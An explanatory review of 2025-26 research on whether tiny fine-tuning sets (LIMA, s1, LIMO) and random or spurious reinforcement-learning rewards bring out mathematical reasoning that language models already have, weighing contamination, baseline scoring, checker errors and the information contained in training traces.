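# Small datasets and random rewards as evidence of reasoning already present in language models

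## What counts as hidden skill, and what can be mistaken for it

In research on language models, a latent capability is a skill that a model has but does not show by default. Elicitation means bringing out such a skill rather than adding a new one. Both terms became central to the study of mathematical reasoning in 2025, when several research groups sharply raised models' scores on mathematics tests with almost no teaching. The groups that built the models s1 and LIMO each used only about a thousand worked solutions. Others used reinforcement learning, which normally rewards right answers, but gave rewards regardless of whether the answers were right. Some models improved anyway. Many readers concluded that the models could already reason and that the training only brought the ability out.

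A hidden skill may well explain some of the large gains from tiny interventions. But such gains can have other causes, and telling the causes apart requires some knowledge of how developers build a model and how researchers score it.

### How developers build a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, through the model and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. OLMo 2, an openly documented model with seven billion parameters, was pretrained on about 3.9 trillion tokens. Some developers then add mid-training, which continues the same process on a curated mixture with more task-focused material. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OLMo 2's mid-training this way.

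Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests and good replies. s1 and LIMO started from instruction-tuned models, so their thousand examples came after training on trillions of tokens of text and a good deal of instruction tuning.

Researchers who want to improve a finished model's mathematics mostly use one of two methods. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they supply questions with example answers and adjust the parameters to make those answers more probable. Training lowers −log p(y | x), where x is the question and y the example answer. For reasoning tasks, the example answer includes a reasoning trace, the written step-by-step working that precedes the result. The formula does not depend on who wrote the examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability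 Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) emphasizes that the same procedure can fit human answers or the output of a much stronger model, so the common description of SFT as "only imitation" is little guide to how much a model can gain from it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions, only an automatic check on the final answer. Its usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of answers to one question, say eight, and a checking program gives each a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then scores every answer against its group:

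Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive score and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the group has no effect on training. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes. Researchers call a reward spurious when it has little, no or negative relation to correctness, and random when it is assigned purely by chance.

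### How the tests work

MATH-500 consists of 500 competition-style problems. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder US contest paper of 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Researchers often combine a year's two AIME papers, but each problem is still worth 3.3 percentage points. A model with an even chance on each of the 30 problems will score at least ten points above or below 50% over a third of the time, by luck alone. On MATH-500, each problem is worth 0.2 points, and luck affects the score much less.

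In both cases a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. A crude checker may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method can shift scores on MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, by up to 10 points, and that one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejections on MATH-500 and no false acceptances. The program also ignores the steps leading to the answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), a scan of 239 correct answers from a mathematics model and its further-trained versions flagged 96.7% as reached by unsound steps. A higher score is therefore only indirect evidence of better reasoning.

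Most reported scores give the model one attempt per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 2%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 87% of the time. Pass@k can thus show ability that a single-attempt score misses, but random guessing can also raise it. A program that answered an AIME problem with random integers from 0 to 999 would hit the right number within a thousand tries 63% of the time.

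The 2025 scores are no longer remarkable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two freely downloadable models solved 95.8% of AIME 2024 and 92.5% of AIME 2025 without tools, and the best models of 2026 are stronger still. The question that remains of interest is whether a gain in score is evidence of a hidden skill.

### A working definition

A low score doesn't show whether a model lacks a skill or has it but doesn't use it. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints (saved stages of training) from the OLMo family, each of which solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. It is harder to judge how much of the skill behind the 55% score was there before this training, because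 rewarding right answers also teaches.

A usable definition of latent capability therefore has to consider the intervention as well as the score. Latent capability is performance that a model reaches through an intervention that supplies too little information to teach the skill, so most of the competence must come from earlier training.

"Too little information" can be made fairly exact. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. The trainer presents n examples one at a time and records, before each update, how badly the model predicts the example's answer (its loss ℓᵢ). The sum of these losses, minus n times the finished model's average loss on fresh questions, is the excess description length:

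EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Suppose the loss over 100 examples averages 1.5 bits during training and the finished model's loss on new questions is 1.0 bit. Then the model has gained about 50 bits of generally useful information from the examples. If the labels are random, the measure averages zero, however long the training lasts, because nothing in the labels helps with new questions.

Donoway and colleagues also explain why very little information can be enough. A model might reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of answer the questioner wants, without having to teach the model addition. Measurements on real models are consistent with this. In *Bits That Count*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, a few bits from a single example often unlocked a large fraction of a model's best performance, while teaching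 a new skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Because that gap is measured against full fine-tuning, the result shows that changing a few parameters can give access to a skill, but not where the skill came from.

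Measured in bits, the training sets in the 2025 experiments may not be small. If each of a thousand examples contains a few thousand words of working, the model has processed a few million words, which could be enough to teach it something.

Li and Liu instead ask whether the model could already produce the behaviour within a practical number of attempts. If so, training that makes the behaviour more frequent is elicitation. Training creates a capability only if it brings new behaviour within reach. Their formula for training that holds a model close to its starting behaviour shows how much reweighting existing answers can raise a success rate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how tightly the model is tied to its starting point. At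 β = 0.25 the factor is about 55, so the success rate rises from 2% to 53%, although the model produces no answer that it could not produce before.

The two tests can give different results. For example, a long RLVR run supplies a lot of information about which answers are right, but it may only reweight outputs the model could already produce. The information test is better suited to tiny interventions, while pass@k is the natural way to apply Li and Liu's test.

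### Why it matters to whoever assesses a model

The practical difference between a latent skill and an absent one is how many resources it takes to obtain. Donoway and colleagues observe that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a model a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. This applies most directly to open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further. Since OpenAI cannot revoke access after such a release, it holds that a rigorous assessment beforehand should include testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning.

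Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" capability threshold in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss. An assessor who tested only default behaviour would have had to guess what fine-tuning could bring out. That guess would have been very different for someone who believed that a thousand examples or a random reward can bring out almost any skill than for someone who put the gains reported in 2025 down to leaked test problems.

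### Five explanations for a large gain

The model may have learned to do the mathematics in pretraining but made poor use of that ability because of how it answered by default, for instance with short replies and little checking. The intervention would then have changed how the model answers.

A model that seems to have hidden skill may instead have remembered the test problems. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in training data, is suspected in Qwen2.5-Math, the family of mathematics models in which researchers saw large gains from spurious rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math acknowledge possible contamination because the training and validation parts of the MATH collection are so similar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that uninformative rewards push such a model away from general reasoning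 and towards retrieving stored answers. Training would then bring out something already in the model, but not skill at mathematics.

The measured gain from training is inflated if the starting score is too low. An unsuitable prompt, a length limit that cuts off the working or a checker that misses the answer can all hide ability that the model shows under better conditions. Training then raises the score by fixing how the model presents its answers. Donoway and colleagues note that models learn an answer format in a quick early burst, which an observer can mistake for progress on the skill.

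Training may also have amplified a habit peculiar to one model family. Suppose a family often uses code reasoning, writing Python as part of its working and predicting the output without running the code, and its answers are more often right when it does. Any procedure that strengthens common habits will then raise that family's score, whatever the reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn more generally that benchmark gains can come from quirks of a training pipeline.

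Finally, the training may have added information. Worked solutions from a stronger model contain methods as well as a style. Information could also enter when the rewards are random. Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness, but they assume that nobody uses the answer key in any training decision, such as when to stop or which run to keep.

| Explanation | Observation that would separate it from the others | What the rival explanations predict instead |
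|---|---|---|
| Unused skill | Starting from a fair baseline, the gain appears on newly written problems, and the untrained model already solves many of them in some of its attempts | No gain on new problems if the model remembered the old ones; near-zero pass@k at the start if training added the skill |
| Remembered problems | The gain appears on published problems and disappears on equally hard ones written after the developers collected the training data | Similar gains on old and new problems |
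| Starting score too low | A better prompt, a longer answer limit or a fairer checker gives the untrained model most of the gain | The gain requires training |
| Habit of one model family | The same procedure fails in other families, and suppressing the habit in the first family removes the gain | The gain survives without the habit |
| Added information | The gain shrinks when researchers remove or corrupt the content of the examples, and the trained model solves problems that the untrained one misses in hundreds of attempts | Almost any example in the right style works equally well |

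A single observation can mislead. A second model family that fails to improve may lack the skill, so the habit explanation also needs the suppression test. A model that does equally well on old and new problems may still have a starting score that understates its skill on both. Several explanations can also apply at once. In a gain of 30 points, ten could be due to a bad prompt, a few to leaked problems, and the rest to real but unused skill. An experiment that rules out contamination would not show whether the prompt contributed.

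## The LIMA, s1 and LIMO experiments

Researchers at Meta and three universities claimed in 2023 that a thousand good examples can be enough to fine-tune a chatbot called LIMA. The 2025 papers on the reasoning models s1 and LIMO both compare their results with that work.

### A thousand examples for a chatbot

In early 2023, developers usually turned a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on a large instruction dataset, sometimes with millions of examples, and then applying reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this a strong base model needs. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on exactly 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in total, and used no reinforcement learning.

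Four hundred of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but uniform answers, all in the voice of a helpful assistant, so they kept only high-scoring Stack Exchange answers of moderate length and threw out any written in the first person.

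Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of five other models, choosing which of two responses they preferred. They rated LIMA's response as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through reinforcement learning. Alpaca 65B is the cleanest comparison because it started from the same base model as LIMA but had 52,000 training examples instead of 1,000. The workers tended to prefer LIMA's responses to Alpaca's.

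Zhou and colleagues explained the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that fits a model to users' wishes, teaches it which format to use in its answers. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, because learning a format requires little training.

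The experiment supports this for chat. The prompts asked for trip itineraries, recipes, parenting advice and the like, and responses could not exceed 2,048 tokens. Crowd workers picked the answer they preferred without an answer key, so a response could win by being clear and well laid out. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether LIMA could solve competition problems, where one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

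### How the s1 team chose its examples

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) used the same number of examples as LIMA to train a model for hard reasoning. OpenAI had shown with its model o1 that accuracy rises when a model reasons longer before answering, but had not published its method. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to reproduce this effect.

The s1 team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites, and another 12,000 came from MATH. The rest included questions from science olympiads, law-school admission tests, crosswords and 182 probability questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams. For each question, the team had Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, write a reasoning trace and an answer. The training examples therefore came from a stronger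 model than the one they were about to train, which scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 in the team's own measurements, against 60.0% for Gemini Flash Thinking.

They then cut the collection down by quality, difficulty and diversity:

- **Quality.** They dropped questions on which the request to Gemini had failed, and ones with formatting faults such as references to missing images. That left 51,581.
- **Difficulty.** They gave the questions to two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and discarded any that either model solved. That left 24,496.
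- **Diversity.** They sorted the questions by field, picked a field at random and drew one question from it, with a strong preference for long reasoning traces. They repeated this until they had 1,000 questions from about 50 fields.

The final thousand questions in s1 include 384 that went through lighter filtering because they came from trusted collections, such as past AIME papers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the two models used in the difficulty test, was also the model later trained on the dataset. Many of the final examples therefore show an attempt at a problem that this model had failed in the test.

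The s1K dataset contains 4.7 million tokens, about six times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of its answers. The team kept the wrong answers because it cared more about capturing the reasoning process than about correct results. The team removed questions that shared eight consecutive words with a test question.

Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. After training, the model solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, up from eight. Its score rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

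To explain this, Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesized that pretraining had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, so the ability was there and the fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the s1 experiments as part of its own work, still describes them as revealing a reasoning capability latent in the pretrained weights. But fine-tuning on 4.7 million tokens may also be enough to teach a model something new.

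### Budget forcing

s1 writes its reasoning first, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. Budget forcing controls the length of the reasoning by interfering with that marker as the model writes. To cut the reasoning short, the program inserts the marker once the trace reaches a set number of tokens, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to give the best answer it has. To prolong the reasoning, the program blocks the marker when the model is about to produce it and writes "Wait" instead. The model carries on from that word and often checks what it has done. In the team's example, s1 counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the inserted "Wait" it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

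Budget forcing involves no training, and the word "Wait" contains no mathematics, so any gain must come from skill that the fine-tuned model already has. This makes it a very pure case of elicitation, but the effect is small. s1 scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 without budget forcing, 53.3% with one or two "Wait"s, and 56.7% with four, a total gain of two problems out of 30. The gains levelled off at six, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Using "Hmm" or "Alternatively" twice left the score at 50.0%, so "Wait" beat them by one problem. The team also warns that scores can change significantly between runs with the same settings, because a tiny numerical difference deep in a long trace can lead to a different answer.

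The headline scores for s1 with budget forcing are 56.7% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH-500 and 59.6% on GPQA. In the team's own breakdown, no single number of "Wait"s produces all three scores. Four "Wait"s give the AIME score but only 92.2% on MATH-500 and 58.6% on GPQA. The abstract's claim that s1 exceeds OpenAI's o1-preview by "up to 27%" refers to a relative difference. On AIME 2024, o1-preview scored 44.6%, so s1 leads by 12 percentage points, which is 27% of o1-preview's score. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the phrase when the paper appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

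Results on AIME 2025 give budget forcing a little more support, as s1's score rose from 26.7% with no "Wait" to 36.7% with four. But the same team soon built s1.1 from the same thousand questions, using traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists s1.1 as the main reference version, and adding one or two "Wait"s changed neither of its AIME scores.

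Longer reasoning was not always better. In another test, the team sampled s1's answers repeatedly until the reasoning came in under a set length, and accuracy fell as the permitted length grew. The team suspects that short traces tend to come from the model being on the right track from the start, while long ones often mean that it made a mistake and had to backtrack. Extra reasoning also doesn't seem to make up for missing facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the researchers appended "Wait" up to 12 times to the reasoning of models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, and concluded that longer reasoning was not yet an effective way to improve answers on tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

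### Random thousands and the full 59,000

If a thousand traces only show the model how to answer, the choice of traces should not matter much. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by training the same starting model on other selections from their collection, with reasoning capped at about 30,000 tokens in every case.

Training on a random thousand questions raised the MATH-500 score from 84.0% to 90.6%, most of the way to the selected thousand's 93.0%. Almost any set of Gemini's traces was enough on this test, as one would expect if the model mainly needed a different way of working. The choice of questions seemed to matter more on AIME 2024, where the random thousand gave 36.7% and the selected thousand 50.0%, a difference of four problems. A thousand questions spread evenly over the fields, regardless of difficulty, gave 26.7%, the same as the starting model before this training, although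 that set raised the MATH-500 score to 91.2%.

Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, one problem more than training on the selected thousand, and took 394 GPU-hours instead of seven. The team concluded that the full collection brings no substantial gain. But their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the data are also consistent with a large benefit from more examples. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 reasoning examples, doesn't settle the matter, because Muennighoff and colleagues list its AIME 2024 score as 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another. They leave open whether a thousand examples could match it.

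Truncating the training examples can also undo the gain. Cutting them off at 4,096 tokens removed the endings of 74% of them, and the resulting model reasoned for about 20,700 tokens per AIME problem and scored 30.0%. A model trained on whole examples reasoned for about 7,000 tokens and scored 50.0%. The examples must therefore supply more than long reasoning. They also seem to show the model how to finish its reasoning and commit to an answer.

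The team also tried to get the same improvement without training. They had the starting model attempt each problem 64 times and took its most common answer, but this did not match s1. The result is weak evidence against a hidden skill, because majority voting is a poor way to find one. If the model reaches the right answer in five of 64 attempts and the same wrong answer in six, the wrong answer wins the vote even though the model can sometimes solve the problem.

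### LIMO's smaller, hand-picked set

In early February 2025, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) reported a similar experiment with 817 examples. The name deliberately recalls LIMA, and Pengfei Liu worked on both papers. The team started from the same model as s1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but put much more human effort into selecting the examples.

LIMO began with tens of millions of problems. It removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, solved too often. This left 817 problems. LIMO gathered solutions to them from official answer sheets, human experts and several models, and kept only those with the right answer, whereas some of s1's examples have wrong answers. It then used rules and a language model to pick solutions that spend more words on the hard steps, explain how each idea leads to the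 next, and check their results very often.

The trained model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500. A second version, dated 30 July 2025 on the project's code page (GAIR-NLP's *LIMO*, 2025), used slightly fewer examples. Ye and colleagues kept problems that a strong reasoning model had solved in only one to three of 32 attempts, then took the 800 with the highest-scoring solutions from this pool of 2,125. The new model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH-500.

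The team also tested LIMO on problems unlike its training data, including Chinese exams, although none of the training problems were in Chinese. On problems from the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics league, the starting model scored 27.3%, the first LIMO 75.4% and the second 84.2%. On China's postgraduate entrance exam, the first version raised the score from 48.2% to 73.4%. It also raised the score on GPQA from 48.0% to 66.7%, even though its training problems were all mathematics. This is some of the best evidence for elicitation in either paper. Mathematics solutions can't have taught the model much biology or chemistry, so it must have known the science already and used it better after training. The gain was smaller on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, where the score rose only from 41.2% to 44.9%.

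Ye and colleagues then trained the model on solutions of different quality to the same 500 problems. Training on the best solutions rather than the worst, which mostly listed steps without checking them, raised scores by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH-500. Harder problems also helped. After training on 500 past AIME problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the model scored 51.5% on AIME 2024 and 91.2% on MATH-500, though none of the training problems came from MATH.

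The number of examples also mattered, though less. In the second version, 400 examples raised AIME accuracy from 16.5% to 57.5%, 800 raised it to 63.3% and 2,000 to 69.6%. The team stresses the diminishing returns, and the first 400 examples did bring 41 of the 53 points gained, but the next 1,600 brought another 12. If the examples only activated an existing ability, accuracy should level off early, so the gradual rise suggests they may also have taught the model something. This inference is tentative because the test has only 30 problems.

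### The 6.5% figure and the starting model's real score

According to LIMO's abstract, accuracy on AIME reached 57.1%, up from 6.5%, and accuracy on MATH reached 94.8%, up from 59.2%. The lower scores are from a version of the starting model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, not from the starting model itself. Before any fine-tuning, the starting model scored 16.5% on AIME 2024 and 79.4% on MATH-500, so training on the large dataset had made it considerably worse.

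The abstract's 40.5-point improvement across ten tests is also measured against the NuminaMath-trained model, which averaged 32.3% to LIMO's 72.8%. The starting model averaged 49.9%, so LIMO gained about 23 points over it. That is still a large gain from 817 examples, but it is little more than half the figure in the abstract.

Ye and colleagues attribute the harm from NuminaMath to its uncurated solutions. Large datasets don't always do harm. The same starting model scored 50.2% on AIME 2024 after training on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, a collection with solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

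| Model, all from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, as measured by Muennighoff and colleagues | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, 1,000 examples, no budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing, headline scores | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Untrained, as measured by Ye and colleagues | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| 100,000 NuminaMath examples | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% |
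| 114,000 OpenThoughts examples | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% |
| LIMO, first version, 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| LIMO, second version, 800 examples | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% |

The two papers report scores ten points apart for the same untrained model on AIME 2024, partly because the teams ran the test differently. The s1 team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero and let the model try each problem once. It solved eight of 30 (26.7%). The LIMO team set the temperature to 0.7 and averaged 16 attempts per problem. The model scored 16.5%, which corresponds to 79 right answers out of 480. A single run is more exposed to luck, and three lucky answers would account for the gap.

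The sampling method can't fully explain the disagreement, because on MATH-500 both teams took one attempt per problem at temperature zero, and their results still differ by 4.6 points, or 23 problems. The teams used different testing software, and they may have worded the prompt differently or accepted different forms of an answer. Neither paper isolates the cause. The disagreement affects estimates of the gain, since LIMO's first version gained 41 points on AIME 2024 measured from its own team's starting score but 30 measured from the s1 team's.

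### The LIMO hypothesis

Ye and colleagues drew the general conclusion that a few carefully built demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning, however complex the task, if a model has thoroughly learned the relevant knowledge during pretraining. They call this the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, or LIMO hypothesis. They set two conditions. The model must already hold the knowledge in its parameters, and it must have room to apply it through long reasoning before answering. In the formal statement of the hypothesis, the second condition is instead that the examples contain high-quality reasoning chains. The two versions are consistent if the examples mainly serve to get the model to reason at length when it has room to.

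Zhou and colleagues hypothesized in LIMA that a few examples could teach a model the form of a good answer. Ye and colleagues go well beyond this, holding that a few examples can lead a model to solve problems it used to get wrong. They even suggest that reinforcement learning of the kind behind DeepSeek-R1 does the same thing with more computation, searching by trial and error for reasoning that a good teacher could demonstrate.

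The hypothesis could become circular. If a model improves after training on 800 examples, one can say that it already had the knowledge, and if it doesn't improve, that the knowledge was missing. The hypothesis makes a prediction only if someone can judge the model's knowledge without looking at its performance after training.

Ye and colleagues came closest to such a test when they trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on LIMO's 800 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its developers pretrained it on poorer data, especially in mathematics and code. After the same training, the older model scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and about 65% on MATH-500, while the newer one scored 63.3% and 95.6%. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on these examples. The smallest, with three billion parameters, scored 2.5% on AIME 2024,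 and the largest, with 72 billion, scored 68.3%.

Identical examples gave very different results, which is strong evidence that the examples don't supply the skill by themselves. The results are weaker evidence of how much of the final skill was there beforehand. A model with better pretraining can also learn more from the same examples, so it would do better whether they activated old skills or taught new ones. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show how much the examples improved each one. And the newer Qwen model came out months after AIME 2024, so its training data had more chance of including the problems than the older model's did.

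## What the examples themselves contribute

Readers who took s1 and LIMO as proof of hidden skill relied on a short inference. A thousand examples cannot teach competition mathematics, so a model that does well after training on them could already do it. *Continually self-improving AI* draws this inference too. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Whatever the starting model could do, it had learned in pretraining.
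2. The thousand worked solutions held little that the model did not already know.
3. What they added was a way of working, and no mathematics.
4. More examples would have added little, because the model had what it needed.

### What the starting model had learned, and when

s1 and LIMO both began with an instruction-tuned model. LIMO's comparison of an older and a newer Qwen model doesn't isolate pretraining either, because both were instruction-tuned. Some of the credit for a large gain may therefore belong to instruction tuning.

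Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, compared the two stages. Their aim was to make LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis precise enough to measure. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }

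If the program may also use a model's parameters θ, the quantity becomes C(T_δ | θ). The hypothesis is that for many useful tasks C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. In the experiments, a program was a Python script plus whatever it used to adapt the model, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or extra parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the shortest program found gives only an upper bound on it.

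The team tested Olmo3 and SmolLM3, two openly documented model families, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of them. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3's score to 72.2%. The best programs of about this length are mostly prompts with a few examples. Half a kilobyte is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so for school problems this is strong evidence that the program elicited an ability the model already had from pretraining alone.

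Pretrained models needed far more bits to reach their best scores. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its top score of 67.6%. SmolLM3, with three billion parameters, levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training (instruction tuning and any later training), programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the models' scores, and SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of this. Even so, instruction tuning seems to be a large part of why instruction-tuned models are easy to improve.

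By the same measure, if encoding the 4.7 million tokens in s1's examples with the starting model took an average of one bit per token, the examples would contain about a thousand times as much information as the half-kilobyte prompt.

Some evidence also supports the first premise. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that practitioners often find it hard to teach a model new skills after pretraining. In an earlier experiment from the same series, a model pretrained only on error-free solutions did not learn to correct errors, even when it was taught to afterwards. If teaching such skills after pretraining rarely works, a model that starts checking its work after training on a thousand traces probably saw examples of checking in pretraining.

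### The models that wrote the traces

The s1 team's follow-up model, s1.1, is close to a controlled test of the second premise, because it differs from s1 only in using traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. According to the team's model card, published under the name simplescaling, both models score 56.7% on AIME 2024. On the first of the two AIME 2025 papers, s1 solves four of the 15 problems (26.7%) and s1.1 solves nine (60.0%). s1.1 also solves 12 more problems on MATH-500 and answers eight more questions correctly on GPQA. Both models used budget forcing.

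With only fifteen problems, two equally good models could differ by at least five about one time in ten, just by chance. But the other tests show a difference in the same direction. If the traces only prompted the model to think for longer, it shouldn't matter much which strong model wrote them, but it apparently does.

The reason could still be style. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's traces on these thousand questions are longer than Gemini's, and argues that the extra length makes them better training material but also makes small models more repetitive. So s1.1 may have learned to keep working on a problem for longer without learning any new mathematics.

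*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) reports a larger comparison with the same starting model. The model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 after training on 17,000 examples by DeepSeek-R1. After training on 17,000 by a weaker reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, it scored 33.3%, the same as QwQ-32B-Preview itself. That match suggests the student learned from its teacher, although a student trained on a smaller set of QwQ-32B-Preview's mathematics traces scored 40.0%, higher than the teacher. On coding problems, students of the two teachers scored nearly the same.

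The model that solves problems best does not always write the best training examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that traces from the later model QwQ-32B worked better than DeepSeek-R1's, although QwQ-32B scores lower on the tests. On balance, these results count against the idea that the traces held nothing new, but they do not establish that what the traces added was mathematics. A thousand examples are cheap only because other developers had already paid for the computing power used to train the models that wrote them.

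### Form against content

Li and colleagues also tested which part of a trace matters for training. They took 4,618 mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview that ended in a correct answer, made altered versions of the set, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each.

In some versions, the team damaged the content by substituting traces that ended in a wrong answer, replacing digits at random, or removing sentences containing phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". In others, the team damaged the structure. A second language model cut each trace into steps, which the team then shuffled, deleted, or replaced with steps from other problems. The team left the tidy solution at the end of each example intact.

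| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 36.7% | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All "wait"-type sentences removed | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 33.3% | 62.3% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7% | 57.2% |
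| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 10.0% | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure is critical and content has minimal impact. Their evidence about structure is stronger than their evidence about content. Shuffling two-thirds of the steps in the training traces removed almost all of the gain, and training on steps borrowed from other problems left the model 12 points worse than before training. The model trained on fully shuffled traces opened over 92% of its answers with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Another, trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps missing, wrote nine times as much as the starting model and used such phrases 45 times as often, but scored lower. Long answers with frequent reconsideration evidently don't help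 unless the reasoning is coherent.

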